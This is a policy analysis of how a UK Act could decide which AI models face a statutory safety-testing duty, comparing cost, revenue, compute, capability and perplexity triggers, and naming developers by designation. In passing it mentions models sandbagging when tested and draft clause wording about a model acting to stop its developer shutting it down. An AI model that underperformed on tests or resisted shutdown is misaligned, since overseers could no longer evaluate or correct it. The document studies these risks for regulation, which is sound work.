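Whether Meta's Llama 3.1 405B cost more than $100m to train depends on the price assigned to each chip-hour. Training took 30.84 million H100-hours, so it cost more than $100m if each hour is priced above $3.24. In early 2024 Amazon's list price for a server with eight H100 chips was about $98 an hour, or $12.29 per chip. Later that year DeepSeek assumed a rent of $2 an hour for a similar chip when it published its training costs. The table's figures for owned chips are based on the assumption that each chip costs $40,000, including its share of the servers and network,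 runs 90% of the time, and needs 30 cents an hour for power and upkeep.

| How the clause values a chip-hour | Price per hour | Cost of the run | Above $100m? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's list price, early 2024 | $12.29 | $379m | Yes |
| DeepSeek's assumed rent, late 2024 | $2.00 | $62m | No |
| Owned chips, cost spread over two years | $2.84 | $88m | No |
| Owned chips, cost spread over four years | $1.57 | $48m | No |

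If the clause counted what Meta paid for chips, the roughly 16,000 it used for the run would come to $640m at the same assumed price, although Meta could reuse them for other models.

Actual spending is a poor measure for a testing duty because it favours the largest companies. Google designs its own chips and pays less for an hour of computing than a start-up that rents from a cloud provider, so the start-up would cross the threshold with a smaller model. Valuing computing at market prices would treat both companies alike, but someone has to decide which price to use. Few companies rent thousands of chips at the list price, and the discounts in long contracts are usually confidential.

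SB 1047 left the cost estimate to the developer, who only had to make it "reasonably". The bill also tied fines to the cost of the computing, up to 10% for a first violation and 30% for later ones, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes. A low estimate could therefore exempt a model from the law or, if the model was still covered, reduce the fine. AISI could prevent this by publishing an hourly price for each common chip every quarter. But a model's cost would then be roughly its training compute multiplied by a published price, so Parliament might as well base the threshold on compute.

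The clause must also define which expenses count. Suppose a developer spends $60m on the final run, $25m on failed runs, $90m on experiments, $70m on staff and $15m on data. The model's cost is $60m if the clause counts only the final run, $85m if it adds the failed runs and $260m if it includes everything. DeepSeek used the narrowest definition for its figure of about $5.6m for V3, the model from which it built R1. It multiplied 2.8 million chip-hours by $2 and left out earlier research and experiments.

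Failed runs add nothing to the finished model's capabilities unless the developer reuses their weights, so a UK clause should count their cost only in that case. Staff and data costs are better left out too, because the same engineers and licensed texts serve several models and any split between them would be arbitrary. Experiments matter more, since developers learn from them how to train a strong model cheaply. A pending Michigan bill counts spending on experiments without attributing it to particular models. According to CSIS, the bill covers a developer that spent more than $5m on computing for the model and more than $100m on computing for all its models over the previous 12 months.

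Setting the threshold in pounds adds a currency problem, because chips and cloud services are usually priced in dollars. With a threshold of £80m, a run that cost $104m would be covered at $1.25 to the pound (£83m) but not at $1.35 (£77m). The Act should specify an official exchange rate and the date on which it is taken. The best date is the start of training, because the developer then knows whether the run is covered before it commits the money.

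### What cheaper computing does to a fixed sum

At the efficiency Meta achieved with Llama 3.1, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 70 million H100-hours, which cost $140m at $2 an hour. If the price of computing halves every two years, the same run will cost $70m after two years and $35m after four. Within about a year, a model trained with 10^26 operations would no longer meet both of SB 1047's conditions. After four years, a model would need almost 3 × 10^26 operations to be covered.

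SB 1047 would have made this worse by raising the $100m cost threshold each year in line with consumer prices. With inflation at 3%, the threshold would be about $113m after four years, and a model would need 3.2 × 10^26 operations to be covered. A state agency could have lowered the compute threshold from 2027, but Inside Global Tech points out that the agency could not change the $100m. Once the cost condition was the harder one to meet, lowering the compute threshold would not have covered any more models.

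If training methods also become twice as efficient every year, an ability that costs $140m today would cost $17.5m in two years. The biggest developers would stay above a fixed threshold because their budgets are growing, and the models that fell below it would come from companies a year or two behind them. If chips became scarce and the price of renting them rose, the same threshold would cover more models, even though the models had not changed.

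By contrast, a fixed revenue test of $500m covers more developers each year as AI companies' sales grow and prices rise with inflation.

### The case for a revenue test, and whom it misses

Revenue is easier to check than training cost. A company of any size has to keep accounts, an outside auditor usually signs them, and a regulator can read the total without knowing about chips. The developer also knows its revenue for the past year before it starts a new training run. Complying with any law takes lawyers and staff, and a fixed burden is harder for a small firm to bear.

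That last argument was stronger for SB 53, which requires a lot of paperwork, than it would be for a testing duty. Suppose a start-up has five engineers, each costing $500,000 a year, help AISI for two months. That comes to about $420,000, or 0.3% of the $140m it spent on a run of 10^26 operations. A delayed release could cost it more, but revenue is a poor measure of whether a company can afford to wait.

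A revenue test combined with a high compute threshold protects very few firms that are small in the ordinary sense, because a developer needs a great deal of money to reach the compute threshold. A developer with low sales must get that money from investors, a parent company or a government. Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024 by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised about $3bn by spring 2025 without selling a product. A revenue test would exempt such a company however capable its model became.

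Developers that give their models away can also fall below a revenue threshold. DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, and anyone can download its main models for free. Alibaba also releases free models, but its online shops put its revenue far above $500m, so a revenue test would treat similar models from the two companies differently. Counting only UK sales, as some turnover tests in competition law do, would exempt still more foreign developers. The compute threshold may exclude these models anyway. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, noted that DeepSeek's latest models fell below 10^26, although US government tests had found them far easier to hijack than comparable American models.

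A revenue test alone would catch many companies needlessly. Tesco has sales of more than £60bn a year, but AISI has no reason to test a model that predicts its demand for bread. Adding a compute threshold would remove nearly all such cases, but the revenue test would then do little except exempt developers that exceed the compute threshold but have low sales. AISI has at least as much reason to test these developers' models as anyone else's.

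Parliament would do better to leave revenue out of the testing duty's scope and use it to decide who pays for running the scheme. New York will charge its large developers shares of the cost of running its law. If Parliament still wants some exemption for small companies, the duty should cover any developer with either £400m in turnover or £100m in yearly spending on computing. The spending threshold would bring in a well-funded laboratory with no sales.

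### Counting connected companies together

Any revenue test needs a rule for corporate groups, or a large company could avoid it by putting its AI work in a subsidiary with no revenue. New York counts the revenue of every affiliate. The New York State Senate text defines an affiliate as a person "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" the developer, directly or through intermediaries. A person can be an individual, so two companies controlled by the same owner are affiliates. Elon Musk controlled both xAI and the social network X before they merged in March 2025, so under this definition X's revenue would already have counted towards xAI's total.

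The definition does not specify how much influence amounts to control. The UK's Companies Act 2006 has a more detailed test, under which one company is the parent of another if it holds most of the votes, can appoint most of the board, or has the power to exercise a dominant influence. A scope clause could adopt that test in a few words, but the test would still leave gaps.

Two large companies might each own half of a joint venture that trains a model, so that neither has a majority, and the venture may sell nothing. New York's definition of a person includes joint ventures and groups "acting in concert", which might let a court treat the owners as one developer, but a UK clause should not depend on courts doing so. It could provide: "A developer's turnover includes the turnover of any person who holds 25% or more of its shares or votes and either supplies its computing power or has the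 right to use its models." The second condition excludes pension funds and other passive investors, whose income would otherwise make almost any start-up look large.

Spin-offs are harder to cover, because a revenue test looks back at the previous year. A laboratory that leaves its parent in January with a half-trained model has no revenue from the previous year, and the parent's revenue no longer counts once it gives up control. The clause could count the former parent's revenue for three years after the separation. Fast-growing companies can also escape the test for a time. A company with revenue of $60m in 2026 and $600m in 2027 would not count as large under the American laws until January 2028, by which time it might have released several models.

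The regulator also needs to know who owns each developer. From January 2027, the New York State Legislature's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) will require large private developers to name everyone who owns 5% or more of the company or has done so in the previous five years. The state will publish a list of developers that file. But only large developers have to file, so a company that wrongly treats itself as small because it has left out an affiliate discloses nothing. A UK Act with a revenue test should require an ownership statement from every developer above the compute threshold, whatever its revenue.

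## Writing a capability trigger

A capability trigger could cover a cheap, capable model that falls below both a compute threshold and a monetary one. Parliament could name in the Act the capabilities it fears, such as helping with biological weapons, attacking computer systems or escaping human control. The duty would then cover a small model that could guide an amateur through making a pathogen, but not a very large one that could only translate.

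A trigger that applies the duty only to dangerous models is circular. AISI tests a model to find out whether it is dangerous, so somebody would have to know the result before the law required the test. The trigger also gives developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, because a developer that never looks can truthfully say it knows of none.

The law can't avoid this circularity by requiring tests of every model, as medicines regulators do for every new drug, because there are far too many models. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, note that public repositories host millions of models, many of them modified copies of a much smaller number of originals. The law therefore needs a cheaper indicator of danger. Toh and Jain, whose proposal concerns who may use which AI systems, rank three indicators by cost and accuracy. Training compute is the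 cheapest and least accurate, followed by scores on benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks), and then by evaluations aimed at a particular danger, which are the most expensive and most accurate. They would use those evaluations to decide which models count as frontier models, but a testing duty can't use them to decide which models it covers, because they are the tests it would require.

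### Thresholds in company policies, EU law and a British bill

The most detailed capability thresholds are in the safety policies that developers publish. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with such a policy, none of them Chinese. This edition predates the 2026 revisions.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since 8 July, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon that could do catastrophic damage. It crosses the higher one if a well-funded team could use it to develop a new kind of weapon without recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists the team would need if the best AI models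 were those of 2023. Footnotes specify that the team has millions of dollars and recent PhDs, that the specialists number in the hundreds, and that the damage is at least comparable to that of COVID-19.

That fixed year solves a problem a UK drafter would also face. If the duty depended on how much a model adds to what people can already do, including with earlier models, developers could go from harmless models to dangerous ones in small steps without ever triggering it.

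Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is partly numerical. A model crosses it if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if better hardware and methods normally multiply effective compute by nine each year, they would have to multiply it by 81. A regulator could check for this doubling only with several years of the company's internal data.

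Anthropic concedes that it cannot yet specify which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. It asks for a strong argument instead, and accepts that developers may disagree widely about what a good one looks like. It has also issued nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. Open wording works for a company that interprets and rewrites its own policy as it goes, but Parliament could not amend an Act that often.

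OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cyber capabilities and AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* sets two levels. A "High" capability could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and a "Critical" one could introduce unprecedented ways of causing it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary, points out that the framework does not describe the evaluations in detail.

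OpenAI has had to apply these levels while still unsure what its model could do. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had yet to release. It had reached this view the night before, based on a few days of internal evaluations and expert opinion. A statutory testing duty would be better worded to cover models whose developer "cannot rule out" a critical capability than models that "have" one, because doubt is the reason to test. The first wording would have covered Astra that day, but the second might not have.

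On 17 April 2026 Google DeepMind added "Tracked Capability Levels" to its *Frontier Safety Framework*. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a summary of the changes, these trigger an assessment once a risk becomes significant but before the model reaches a "Critical Capability Level". A UK Act could usefully copy this by requiring testing at a lower level of ability than the one at which a minister could restrict a model.

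GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes company policies as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. But the two American laws use compute to determine which developers they cover. SB 53 then requires the large developers it covers to define their own capability thresholds.

The EU comes closer to a capability trigger. Under its AI Act, a model poses systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The compute threshold only creates a presumption of this, and the Commission can designate a model below it, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, if the model has equivalent capabilities or impact. Annex XIII lists what the Commission must consider:

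- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute, or signs of it such as cost, time and energy
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- benchmarks and evaluations, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once 10,000 registered business users there have access
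- the number of registered end-users.

This list would let the Commission cover a model like Kimi K2, which did well on benchmarks after only 3 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training. But a developer would find it hard to tell in advance whether its model is covered, because the list sets no benchmark score and gives no weights for its items. Two of the seven items measure how many people use the model, which is a poor reason to test whether it can help with weapons, since one user is enough to cause harm.

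Britain also has a draft capability definition, though it was written for a ban rather than a testing duty. In September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, a private member's bill drafted by the campaign group ControlAI. According to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, the bill targets systems that could seriously damage UK security through their capability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the relevant human authorities. Private members' bills rarely become law.

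The definition would not work as a trigger for testing, because testing would come rather late if AISI already knew that a model could render the authorities ineffective. The wording may also be wider than intended, since a model that could disable a police force's radio network arguably has the capability to make a human authority ineffective. The bill also aims to monitor and restrict precursors to such systems, which would be more relevant to a testing duty.

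### Ways round the circularity

Parliament could require developers to assess their own models. Toh and Jain consider this fast but note that nobody independent checks the result. A developer that wants to avoid a delay also has a reason to test less thoroughly, so the Act would have to specify the minimum tests and make the developer keep the results. The requirement could apply to every model above a low compute threshold, such as 10^24 FLOP, including models from companies with no published safety policy.

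A short screening test written by AISI would leave less to the developer's judgement. Suppose that 1,000 models a year exceed the compute floor, ten of them are dangerous, and screening costs £5,000 a model, or £5m in total. If the screen flags nine of the dangerous models and 3% of the harmless ones, AISI has 39 models to test in full. After screening, its £80m budget leaves at most £1.9m for each. If the screen still flags nine dangerous models but only 1% of the harmless ones, AISI has 19 to test and up to £3.9m for each. It would be worth spending much more on a more accurate screen, because it would double the money available for each full test.

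The screen should have a separate part for each danger, because a model trained only on biology might fail a test of general knowledge and still be good at designing pathogens.

Another option is to compare each model with the best one AISI has tested, much as the EU's definition does. Suppose the duty covers any model that scores at least 90% of the best score. If the best model scores 80, the threshold is 72. If the best score rises to 95 a year later, the threshold rises to 85.5, and the duty would not cover a new model that scores 80, even though it matches the previous year's best model. If that earlier model could help people make weapons, so can the new one. Its developer may also publish the weights, since open-weight models are only months behind the best models. The Act could stop the threshold from rising too far by barring AISI from setting it above the score of any model AISI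 has already found dangerous.

Parliament could also presume that a model is dangerous and let the developer prove otherwise, as the EU does for models above its compute threshold. This works less well for a testing duty, because most of the evidence a developer would need is what the test would produce. A rebuttal saves effort only when the developer can easily show that the model isn't dangerous, for example because it only forecasts the weather, or because it does worse on every screening test than a model AISI has already cleared. The duty should continue to apply while AISI considers a rebuttal, or developers will use rebuttals to delay testing.

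### What benchmark scores can and cannot support

Every option except pure self-assessment depends on scores, and a fixed score goes out of date quickly. For example, when Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. By September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6% on a revised version, as the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported that month, and Epoch AI declared the benchmark saturated, meaning that it could no longer distinguish between the best models. A bill can take longer than those 14 months to get through Parliament and come into force.

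Saturation creates a legal problem for both kinds of rule. A fixed threshold of 50% would at first have covered no models, and would later cover every ordinary model that reached it. A rule that covered models within five points of the leader would now include everything above 92.6%, and could not distinguish a model that barely reaches that score from one that would do as well on a much harder test. The Act should therefore describe the danger and leave AISI to choose the benchmark. Bommasani and colleagues similarly advise policymakers to provide for replacing a metric as well as changing its value.

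AISI should also own the questions. OpenAI paid for the original FrontierMath problems and had access to most of them, which would be awkward if the score determined OpenAI's legal duties. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not, and the score then stops measuring ability. Keeping the questions secret reduces that risk, but a developer then can't check on its own whether the duty covers it. AISI could publish sample questions and the pass mark, keep the real questions secret, and return a score within days.

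Small benchmarks add an element of chance. On a test with 50 questions, a model that can answer 45% of such questions will still score 50% or more about 28% of the time. With 1,000 questions, this almost never happens. A developer whose model scores just above the threshold on a short test could reasonably ask for a retest, but one whose model scores just below it will not. The rule therefore has to fix the number of runs in advance and use the average score.

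Scores also depend on how many attempts and which tools the testers give a model. If a model solves a task on 10% of attempts, it has a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten tries and a 99% chance in fifty. Tools can matter even more. In 2024 Google's Project Zero security team gave language models a debugger, a code browser and a way to run scripts, and reported a perfect score on a set of software-exploitation tasks where the best published result had been 5%. A score threshold in statute is meaningless unless the rule also fixes the tools, the number of attempts and the computing budget. Models may also deliberately underperform when tested, which is known as sandbagging and is one of OpenAI's listed research areas.

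### The dispute over perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a yardstick that avoids some of these problems. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. For each token, the model gives a probability p to the token that actually comes next, and the developer averages over all N tokens:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × sum of ln p

This is the same quantity as pretraining loss, and lower is better. A value of 0.90 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.5, as if the model were choosing among two and a half equally likely tokens each time. At 0.69 the perplexity is 2.

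In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued for perplexity as a measure that developers could compare and use in shared safety standards. Pachocki proposed "common limits" that no developer would cross until people could understand and monitor AI behaviour better. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes Pachocki as expecting further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70.

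Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up the idea on 30 November in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the two called perplexity OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ" but did not say where the first limit should be or who would enforce it.

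The proposal is about limiting development, but perplexity could also be used to trigger a test. It has an advantage over compute, because when a better training method produces a stronger model from the same number of operations, perplexity falls while the compute total stays the same. Developers can also measure it with little compute as soon as pre-training ends, well before anyone can test the finished model.

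Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He praised loss as a research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pre-training. But he objected to using it as a limit, arguing that it misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning.

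The evidence for the first objection is strong. In Anthropic's figures, as given by 极客慢生活 (2026) in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, three older OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3, had losses between 0.902 and 0.904 but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's index of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss of 0.876 but scored only 137. A trigger at 0.88 would have covered GPT-4.5 and missed o3, the more capable model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, makes a similar point about OpenAI's graph, which shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 although they are almost three years apart.

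In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much a perplexity rule would miss over time. The study uses perplexity and release date to predict the scores of 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, on Epoch AI's capability index. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0), while the best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year. On that trend, a model just outside a fixed perplexity line in 2028 would score about 14 points higher than one just outside it in 2026, a gap equal to roughly a year's progress at the open-weight frontier. Ivanov cautions that the result may not carry over to closed models.

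A developer can easily avoid the rule by making its model look worse. Ivanov's extreme example is a model that never outputs the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity on that text is infinite, but it could be highly capable in every other way. Even without cheating, scores are hard to compare because developers divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a file equally well, with a total loss of 900. If one divides the file into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, the first has an average loss of 0.90 per token and the second has 0.69, which is inside the range where Pachocki expects transformative abilities. According to Davidmanheim, Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so the comparison would be misleading for the two companies that started the argument. Dividing the total loss by characters instead of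 tokens fixes this part of the problem.

The pace of change would also make a capability trigger hard to set. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that log-perplexity at OpenAI fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. At the old rate, a fall from 0.90 to 0.70 would take nine years, and a legislator relying on that trend would have expected a line set at 0.70 to last that long. At the new rate, the same fall would take about 15 months.

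A scope clause could use low perplexity to bring a model under the duty, but it should never use high perplexity to exempt one. This would add unusually efficient models that a compute threshold misses, and o3 would still be covered if it did well on a screening test. AISI would have to measure perplexity on its own unpublished text, with access to the model as it was after pre-training. Kaplan's worry about reinforcement learning also matters less here, since crossing the perplexity threshold would lead to a test rather than stop development.

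### A sample trigger

A clause built from the more workable parts of these options might read:

> (1) The testing duty applies to a model if
> (a) it reaches the pass mark on any screening test AISI has specified for a listed capability, or
> (b) the developer cannot rule out that it has a listed capability.
>
> (2) A model has a listed capability if, with tools and computing that cost a user no more than £100,000, it could
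> (a) enable a person with a science degree but no specialist training to make a biological or chemical weapon capable of killing 1,000 people,
> (b) find and exploit, without human direction, an unknown flaw in software that runs on a million or more devices, or
> (c) continue to operate after its developer has tried to shut it down.
>
> (3) In applying (2)(a), disregard any help the person could get from another AI model.
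>
> (4) AISI must not set a pass mark for a listed capability above the score of any model it has found to have that capability.

In *R v Rimmington* (2005), the House of Lords held that nobody should be punished under a law unless it is clear enough for them to know beforehand what it forbids. Paragraph (1)(a) easily meets this standard once AISI has published the pass mark and the test conditions. Each of the listed capabilities, however, has a borderline case that the numbers in its definition don't settle.

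"Enable" is the hardest word to define, because a student who succeeds with a model's help might have succeeded with a textbook. Parliament could define it as raising the chance of success from, say, 1% to 10%. But a trial would need about 100 people with the model and 100 without it to detect that difference reliably, and it would be unethical to ask them to make a weapon. AISI would have to use harmless laboratory tasks that need similar skills, and experts would have to judge how far the results apply to making a weapon. It would therefore be more honest to require that expert judgement in the Act than to set a percentage nobody can measure.

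Paragraph (2)(b) is too wide. Security researchers already use programs called fuzzers, which find unknown flaws by feeding software large amounts of random input. A weak model that did little more than start a fuzzer and run a standard attack on any flaw the fuzzer found could meet the definition. Adding "that those tools could not find and exploit without the model" would exclude such a model.

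Paragraph (2)(c) accidentally covers every open-weight model, because a downloaded copy keeps working whatever the developer does to its own servers. The drafter meant a model that resists control, so the paragraph should read "act, without instruction from any person, to prevent its developer from shutting it down". AISI could then test whether a model does this by giving it the opportunity in a closed system.

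Read literally, "cannot rule out" in (1)(b) covers almost any capable model, since nobody can prove that an ability is absent. "Has reasonable grounds to suspect" is narrower and familiar to British courts, and would still have covered Astra in August 2026. But two careful developers could read the same results differently, so a fine for guessing wrong would be unfair. AISI could instead send the developer a written notice, with reasons and a right of appeal, requiring it to submit the model. The developer would break the law only if it hid its results or ignored the notice.

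## Designating named developers

A written notice that requires one developer to submit one model already designates that developer on a small scale. Parliament could apply the whole testing duty this way, with a minister or regulator naming every company it covers. Each company would then know whether it was covered without having to count FLOPs, and AISI would deal with perhaps ten companies, several of which it already works with.

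### The case for regulating companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, made the main case for this approach. They argue that a law on frontier AI should apply to large developers, because the danger comes from everything a developer does, not only from its models. For example, a company might fail to protect a training method, and a foreign state could steal it and use it to build its own powerful model. An employee might sabotage the systems that keep the company's models under control. Duties that cover only the properties of models would address neither risk.

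Models can also be more dangerous when used together. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with a very capable agent that has no secret information about biological weapons, and a much weaker model that does. A compute threshold might cover only the agent, although the risk comes from using both. They raise the same worry about dozens or hundreds of small models working in parallel.

They compare AI with banking and medicines. A drug doesn't usually become riskier after it leaves the factory, so the law can approve it as a product. A bank's services can suddenly become dangerous if the bank's processes fail, so American law regulates much of finance by company rather than by product. A widely used AI system is more like a bank's services, because its developer keeps changing the model and the software around it.

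Their approach also avoids having to define what counts as a new model. A covered developer would regularly report any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it had found. Between reports, it would disclose any decision likely to bring a large gain in capability, whether it called the result a new model, an update or a new product. That would suit AISI well because developers often change a model's weights without changing its name.

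Finally, there are few such companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that the United States has five to ten, and expect that group to change much more slowly than the models do. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from September 2024, beat many frontier models at coding but almost certainly used less than 10^26 FLOP. A company-based rule would have covered it anyway because OpenAI made it.

The sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1bn on research and development of general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or who plans to in the current one. It does not name any developers.

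Much of this supports rules on security, internal governance and reporting more than it supports a testing duty. AISI tests models and can't test a company's whole activity, so a clause that names companies still has to determine which of their models AISI tests.

### Objections to naming companies

Designating a company covers its minor models as well as its best ones. If ten designated developers each released a dozen models and large updates a year, AISI would receive 120, eight times what it has been testing. The Act could deal with this by requiring each designated developer to send AISI a quarterly list of the models it was training, using or preparing to release, with their training compute and any screening scores. AISI would then choose which to test. A developer could still make an important model sound unremarkable, so AISI would need the power to ask for more information.

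Newcomers are a harder problem. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, when few people outside the field had heard of the company. If a regulator had opened a nine-month investigation the next day, DeepSeek would have released new versions of its models in March, May, August and September before it ended. A spending test might not have helped, because DeepSeek was notable for training its models cheaply. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach may be inadequate if dangerous abilities spread to developers well behind the frontier, and that they have no very good answer for those developers. A UK Act would therefore need a second route that starts from the model, such as a screening test.

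Designation also lets a minister trade exemption from the duty for other things the government wants. The government signed cooperation agreements with Anthropic in February 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025, and it wants AI companies to invest in Britain. A minister could leave a company off the list to secure a data centre, or because the US government asked. A listed company can go to court, but nobody has an obvious interest in suing over a company that was left off. However, a public list, unlike a private calculation of FLOP, lets journalists and MPs see who is missing and ask why.

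### Why the names would not be in the Act

Parliament could avoid ministerial favouritism by naming developers in the Act itself. It probably won't, because that could make the bill hybrid, and hybrid bills go through a slower procedure. The Speaker's usual definition of a hybrid bill, which an MP relied on in Hansard (1990), is a public bill that affects one private interest differently from others "of the same category or class". A bill that imposed testing on Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta but not on xAI would fit that definition.

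General wording usually avoids hybridity, even when everybody knows whom the bill is aimed at. *Handling a Bill in Parliament*, the official guidance for drafters, notes that a bill that would otherwise be hybrid may not be if it is framed more generally. *Hybrid Bills and Parliament* (Evans, 2023) explains that when the government wanted to nationalise the bank Northern Rock, it wrote the Banking (Special Provisions) Bill as a general power, partly to avoid hybridity. That bill became law in February 2008, within three days of its introduction. The Speaker found that amendments on trustee savings banks were not hybrid because they did not single out any individual bank in Scotland from its class (Hansard, 1985).

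Using an existing list to identify developers would not necessarily help. In Hansard (1977), an MP attacked a bill that identified district councils by reference to three existing statutory instruments. The MP quoted the Examiners, the parliamentary officials who decide whether a bill is hybrid, as objecting to a "naked selection" made by "bare naming" instead of by defining a class. A clause that covered "the companies that signed the White House Accord" would invite the same objection.

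Under the Commons standing order in UK Parliament's *Bills which are prima facie hybrid*, a bill that appears to be hybrid goes to the Examiners. If they confirm that it is hybrid, a select committee hears petitions from the people and companies affected, who can bring barristers. The committee may amend the bill, and the second House then holds its own hearings.

Only 15 hybrid bills became law between 1979 and September 2023, according to the Institute for Government's *Hybrid bills*. The Crossrail bill took more than three years and drew 464 petitions in the Commons and 113 in the Lords. Most hybrid bills have been for railway and building schemes that affect many landowners, so their timetables may overstate the delay for an AI bill with five petitioners. But the Holocaust Memorial Bill took from February 2023 to January 2026, with a general election in between, even though Evans counted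 only ten Commons petitions against it.

The risk continues after a bill starts its passage. Erskine May's *After second reading*, part of the standard guide to parliamentary procedure, confirms that either House can send a public bill to the Examiners at later stages. In 1976 a bill to nationalise shipbuilders and aircraft makers had already finished committee when the Speaker ruled that it appeared hybrid. The government avoided the slower procedure by a single vote, in a division so bitter that it had to be held again. A backbench amendment that added one company's name to a general AI bill could start a similar dispute.

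Ministers can't solve this by leaving most of the policy out of the Act. *Handling a Bill in Parliament* records that Lords committees have objected to "skeleton" bills, which give ministers broad powers in place of policy, and to "disguised legislation", meaning rules that belong in law but appear in documents such as codes of practice. A clause that allowed a minister to designate "any AI developer" would attract the first objection. Screening tests could attract the second, because if a pass mark decides who owes the duty, peers may not accept AISI setting that mark in guidance.

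The usual solution is to put the criteria in the Act and name the developers in regulations or a notice. The Lords have a procedure for hybrid regulations, so an Act that uses regulations normally includes a provision requiring each House to treat them as if they were not hybrid. A notice to the company needs no such provision, and a minister can issue the notice in a day.

### What four British regimes suggest

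Britain has several laws that work this way, and their records so far are mixed.

| Regime | Who decides | Main test | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic market status | Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) | High turnover, entrenched market power and strategic significance | About nine months for each of the first investigations |
| Online Safety Act categories | Minister sets thresholds, Ofcom lists the services | Number of UK users and features of the service | 16 months to set thresholds, and about 33 to the planned date for the list |
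| Critical third parties in finance | Treasury | Failure could threaten the stability of, or confidence in, the financial system | No designations in the first 30 months |
| Critical suppliers, in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Sector regulators | An incident could disrupt an essential service, with significant effects on the economy or society | Not yet in force |

Strategic market status is the most developed of the four. Under the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024*, the CMA may designate a company for a digital activity linked to the UK, but only after an investigation. The company must have group turnover above £25bn worldwide or £1bn in the UK, as Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *Changes To The UK Competition Regime* (2025) sets out. An AI law that copied the £25bn figure would not have covered OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025. The wording of *The turnover condition*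 is more useful than the figure, because it requires only that the CMA "estimates" turnover to be above the threshold. A scope clause could likewise require only that AISI estimates training compute to be above a threshold.

The CMA opened its first investigation, into Google's search business, on 14 January 2025. The CMA's timetable in *Google's general search and search advertising services* lists an invitation to comment, roundtables with publishers and advertisers, a proposed decision in June and a hearing for Google in July. More than 80 interested parties gave views. The CMA designated Google on 10 October, three days before the nine-month statutory deadline. It designated Apple and Google for their mobile platforms on 22 October, after an investigation that began on 23 January and took the full nine months. Without a deadline, either case might have taken much longer.

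Designation alone did not change how Google ran its search engine. The CMA began consulting on the first conduct requirements on 28 January 2026, more than a year after it opened its investigation. The Act creating a testing duty should avoid this second stage by setting out what a designated developer must do.

Questions that an AI designation wouldn't raise took up some of those nine months. To find entrenched market power, the CMA has to look at least five years ahead and hear from customers and competitors. AISI would mostly need to know how much compute a developer had used, what it had spent and how its models scored, and nearly all of this is in the developer's own records.

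The CMA also has to define the activity, and new products can fall outside the definition. It left Google's Gemini assistant out of the search designation and promised to keep that decision under review. An AI designation should therefore cover every general-purpose model the developer makes, including future ones.

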